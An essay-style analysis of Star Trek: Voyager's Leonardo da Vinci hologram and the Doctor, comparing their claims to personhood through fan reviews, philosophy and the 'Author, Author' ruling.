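The Doctor argues for getting the emitter back. The blogger wlswarts agrees and ranks the emitter about as high as the computer core, because Janeway has so often needed a doctor who can leave sickbay. On this view, she should have switched Leonardo off at once. No synopsis or review mentions a character asking whether Leonardo has a claim to the emitter, and he can't raise the question himself because he doesn't know what it does for him.

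The device works for holograms other than the Doctor. Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* fan encyclopedia, lists several that ran on it without difficulty, including Leonardo, Michael Sullivan and the medical hologram from another ship, the Equinox. So the choice between the Doctor and Leonardo depends on who has the better claim.

The Doctor probably has the better claim to the emitter, even if Leonardo is a person. He had worn it for about a year, he is the ship's only physician, and Leonardo got it from a thief. Leonardo can also live on the holodeck once he is aboard, so without the emitter he would lose the outside world but still exist. On the planet, he would stop until somebody restarted him. Switching him off there does no harm if he is only a program, but if he is a person, it is like putting a man under anaesthetic without asking. A captain with a crippled ship might still do that, but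 she would need a good reason.

### Leonardo and the Doctor

The clearest difference between them is how they react to confinement. Green, in TrekToday's *Retro Review*, notices signs of claustrophobia in the Doctor once the emitter is gone. Wlswarts describes him as irritable and eager to keep up with events, and considers his scene with Seven of Nine the best character moment in the episode. Others find the same behavior petty. The hosts on SQPN's podcast complain that he cares more about ship's gossip than about the emergency. The original poster in the MetaFilter thread has little sympathy for him being stuck for "a couple of hours", though it was more like ten days, given how long the ship took to reach the planet. Wanting gossip seems a fairly normal reaction to being shut in a room while everyone else is busy.

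Leonardo shows no such distress. Theme Ontology, a database that catalogs stories by theme, lists "the need for freedom" as a main theme of the episode because the Doctor laments losing his freedom while Leonardo is happy without it. The entry also notes a picture of a caged bird at the very end. If the makers chose that picture deliberately, it suits Leonardo, who used to buy caged birds in the market and let them go, according to Giorgio Vasari, the Renaissance biographer whom Janeway mentions to Tuvok.

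Leonardo's contentment doesn't show that he is free, or that he has no interest in being free. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who is carried in his sleep into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes, is glad of the company and stays willingly, but he isn't at liberty, because he couldn't leave. Leonardo's position on the holodeck is much like his. Leonardo does intend to leave for France, but the holodeck could presumably simulate France, and he would never find out that he couldn't leave.

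Leonardo doesn't find out because he doesn't know what he is, which is the second difference between him and the Doctor, who has known from the start that he is a program. But a character can be a person without that knowledge. *The Next Generation* has an example, which Isabelle Roblin mentions in a note in *From Humans to Androids to Holograms*. In "Inheritance" (1993), the android Data meets the wife of the man who built him and discovers that she is also an android but doesn't know it. He and his colleagues discuss whether she would be better off knowing, and none of them concludes that she is not a person because she is mistaken about what she is. Data decides not to tell her.

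Leonardo is also aware of himself in the everyday sense. He knows that he exists, he has plans and regrets, and he is frightened when he thinks he may have died. He lacks a correct theory of what he is made of, but so have most people in history.

Leonardo blames Spanish sailors for the gaps in his memory, while in "Latent Image" the Doctor, also a hologram, suspects that someone has tampered with his. According to *Latent Image* (2021), a recap on Tor.com, the Doctor has the computer copy his last 48 hours of memories and sets a camera to take a picture every five seconds. This is how he finds out that Janeway removed his memories. Leonardo couldn't take such precautions because he doesn't know that anyone could remove his memories.

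Leonardo shows more initiative than the Doctor here, with his maps, his glider and his attack on the patron who provides for him. The Doctor spends the episode waiting. Over the whole series, though, the Doctor's record of initiative is much longer, and includes singing opera and disobeying Janeway to help a group of fugitive holograms.

Leonardo's attack on Tau is also the best evidence of his attachment to Janeway, but a program designed to be her friend would presumably defend her too. The Doctor's attachments look less like part of the design. As Roblin recounts, he began as a backup for a human doctor who could switch him on and off, and his bedside manner was terrible. By "Latent Image" he has friends, including Harry Kim, one of two patients he must choose between. He chooses Kim, then breaks down because he fears he did so out of friendship.

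Mordax applies this kind of reasoning to the Doctor's restlessness. A purely functional medical program probably shouldn't go stir-crazy, because that would be annoying and interfere with its work. The Doctor does, which suggests that there is more to him than his function.

This is a sensible argument for the Doctor, but it can't be used fairly against Leonardo. The Doctor has a narrow job, so anything he does outside it stands out. Leonardo's job is to behave like Leonardo da Vinci, which includes being frightened, loyal, vain or bored, and would include complaining about his confinement. Nothing he could do would count as going beyond his function, whether or not he has an inner life. The comparison is therefore much weaker as evidence against Leonardo's personhood than as evidence for the Doctor's.

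One viewer, Mordax, assumes that the Doctor is properly sapient and Leonardo isn't, but finds the ideas muddy and wishes the series had made the distinction clearer. Another viewer in the same thread, gusottertrout, is more forgiving and likes that the episode at least hints at how differently the two holograms perceive things, even if the series seldom returns to the subject.

The IMDb user tomsly-40015 calls the Doctor basically sentient but thinks Leonardo stretches the idea too far, because if holodeck characters were this independent and helpful, every ship would be full of them. They would do the dangerous repairs and fight off boarders in endless waves, since they feel no pain and don't really die. This is a fair question about the setting, but the more independent the holograms are, the harder it is to justify using them that way. The series had already told a story about this earlier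 in the same season, in "Revulsion", where the Doctor meets a hologram who has killed the crew that treated him as a slave.

### How the others speak of him

In a line quoted by the m0vie blog, Seven of Nine finds it puzzling that even a Vulcan would use a holographic character's name "as if it were alive", and says this seems "somehow illogical". The Vulcan is Tuvok, who uses Leonardo's name despite his own warning to Janeway about the program.

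The blog's reviewer takes the line as a sign that Tuvok has warmed to Leonardo. He may have, but he has also just spent a mission in disguise, having to address Leonardo as a man, and the habit could have stuck. He may also use the name because it is convenient, just as sailors name their ships without thinking they are alive.

Seven's rule also fits the rest of the crew badly. The Doctor isn't alive in the biological sense either, and he has no name. His colleagues call him by his job, although they treat him as one of themselves. Roblin notes that he settles on "Joe" in the last episode, in a future 33 years after he was first switched on. Seven goes by the number she had as a Borg drone, so a test of personhood based on names would favor Leonardo over both her and the Doctor.

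Tau is harder to read, because he behaves partly like a patron and partly like an owner. The workshop and the parties suit a patron, but theLogBook.com calls him Leonardo's "new master", and Memory Beta describes the inventor as being in Tau's possession. The real Leonardo also depended on powerful men. He worked for the Duke of Milan for years, and left when the French drove the duke out. Unlike the duke, Tau could sell Leonardo or switch him off, though the hologram doesn't know this.

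Perhaps Tau just likes having Leonardo around. If so, his position is uncomfortably close to Janeway's. She also provides a workshop, enjoys Leonardo's company and can turn him off at will. She is kinder and more honest than Tau, and she doesn't deal in stolen goods, but Leonardo had a real city to walk around in when he was with Tau.

### Androids, holograms and characters

The philosopher Richard Hanley wrote in *The Metaphysics of Star Trek* (1997, the year the episode aired) that the franchise's concern had shifted from the status of computers in the original series to that of androids in *The Next Generation*, and then to that of individuals generated by the holodeck in *Voyager*. Leonardo belongs to the last group. Roblin quotes this passage, along with one interpretation Hanley offers, that new types of individual gradually gain acceptance as persons as technology progresses.

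Hanley writes about holograms in general, and Roblin writes about Data and the Doctor. Neither judges Leonardo, who doesn't fit easily with the idea that acceptance comes one type at a time. By the fourth season the crew had largely accepted the Doctor, but they still kept Leonardo as entertainment. They seem to have made an exception for the Doctor because they worked with him every day. Roblin also cites the critic David Greven, who notes that earlier *Star Trek* series mostly used holograms for exercise, battle practice and sex, and credits *Voyager* with the first real sympathy for them. Leonardo gets some of that sympathy, although he is still a hobby for the captain.

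Roblin is mainly interested in how audiences came to see the Doctor as a full character. She borrows the novelist E.M. Forster's distinction between flat characters, who stay the same, and round ones, who develop and can surprise us. The Doctor starts flat and becomes round over seven years, as the writers give him music, a family and love affairs. Leonardo appears in two episodes and has one small development, his return to flying, which vsek discounts because Leonardo is "just a holodeck character".

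Janeway is as fictional as Leonardo, but Vsek is ranking people within the story, and how rounded a character is can't settle that ranking. A human guard with one line is a flat character, but he is still a person in the story. The m0vie blog's reviewer suggests that Menosky wasn't much concerned with whether Leonardo is a person and treated him more as a story than as a character. On this reading, Leonardo represents *Star Trek* itself, which is brilliant but unreliable, and Janeway represents the fans who love it anyway. That would explain why the script gives Leonardo such good speeches but so little say in what happens to him.

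### "Author, Author"

"Author, Author", first broadcast on 18 April 2001, near the end of the series, puts the Doctor's status before a legal authority. In DeCandido's recap, the Doctor has written a holonovel, a story that people play through on a holodeck, about a medical hologram whose crew mistreats him. His publisher on Earth, Broht, releases an early draft against the Doctor's wishes and argues that a hologram has no rights to infringe.

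An arbitrator hears the case over a link to Earth that works for only about half an hour a day. Tuvok argues for the Doctor. The crew considers claiming that the novel contains classified information, but Janeway proposes showing that the Doctor is an individual. The witnesses include Seven, who once found it illogical to use a hologram's name. They describe how the Doctor has extended his own program, given her lessons in social behavior and disobeyed orders.

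The ruling, which Roblin quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

1. The Doctor shows many of the traits of a person: "intelligence, creativity, ambition, even fallibility".
2. These traits may be real, or he may only be programmed to simulate them. The arbitrator can't tell.
3. So he won't rule that the Doctor is a person under the law.
4. But the Doctor is "no ordinary hologram", and the legal definition of an artist can stretch to include him.
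5. He therefore controls his own work, and Broht must recall every copy.

The fourth step is generous, since the law defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work, and the arbitrator grants the Doctor the right without deciding whether he is a person. DeCandido likes that the victory is incomplete but complains that nobody mentions Data, whose own hearing should have been the obvious precedent. He thinks most holograms aren't sentient and that those that are need some legal standing. His examples, which don't include Leonardo, are the Doctor, Moriarty and Vic Fontaine, a singer from *Deep Space Nine* who knows he is a hologram.

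The Leonardo hologram would do well on the first step. He is intelligent and creative, he wants glory, and his unfinished works and the crash in the river show that he is fallible. The second step is harder for him than for the Doctor, because the program copies these traits from a man who really had them.

For the fourth step, the hologram would need work of his own, since the *Adoration* and the *Battle of Anghiari* are the historical Leonardo's. The glider is original but is a machine, and the maps are arguably just good surveying. His best evidence might be the drawing he starts of Tuvok's Vulcan ears, a subject the historical Leonardo never drew.

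He would also have to show that he is no ordinary hologram, but a historical figure in a holodeck program is about as ordinary as a hologram can be. According to Memory Beta, the crew of another ship, the Cerritos, takes its own copy of him skeet shooting. Having copies doesn't disqualify him, though, because the Doctor is a standard model too, and the last scene of "Author, Author" shows other holograms of his type working in a mine. The Doctor differs from them mostly because of what has happened to him since he was switched on. Leonardo also has some history of his own, since he worked for Tau and flew off a hillside with Janeway, which the Cerritos copy presumably never did.

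Even if Leonardo won, he would gain very little. He could stop Broht from publishing his sketch of an ear, but the ruling wouldn't entitle him to the emitter or protect him from being switched off. Somebody else would also have to bring the case for him, because he doesn't know he has one.

The judge in Data's hearing, in "The Measure of a Man" (1989), faced the same uncertainty. She couldn't say whether Data had a soul, and wasn't sure that she had one herself, but she ruled that he wasn't Starfleet's property and that she had to give him "the freedom to explore that question himself". Data was a serving officer who had refused to let a scientist take him apart, so his claim was easier to recognize than Leonardo's. But the judge's principle would require more of Janeway than the later ruling does. Leonardo had started to explore the question when he asked whether he was a spirit, and Janeway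 talked him out of it.
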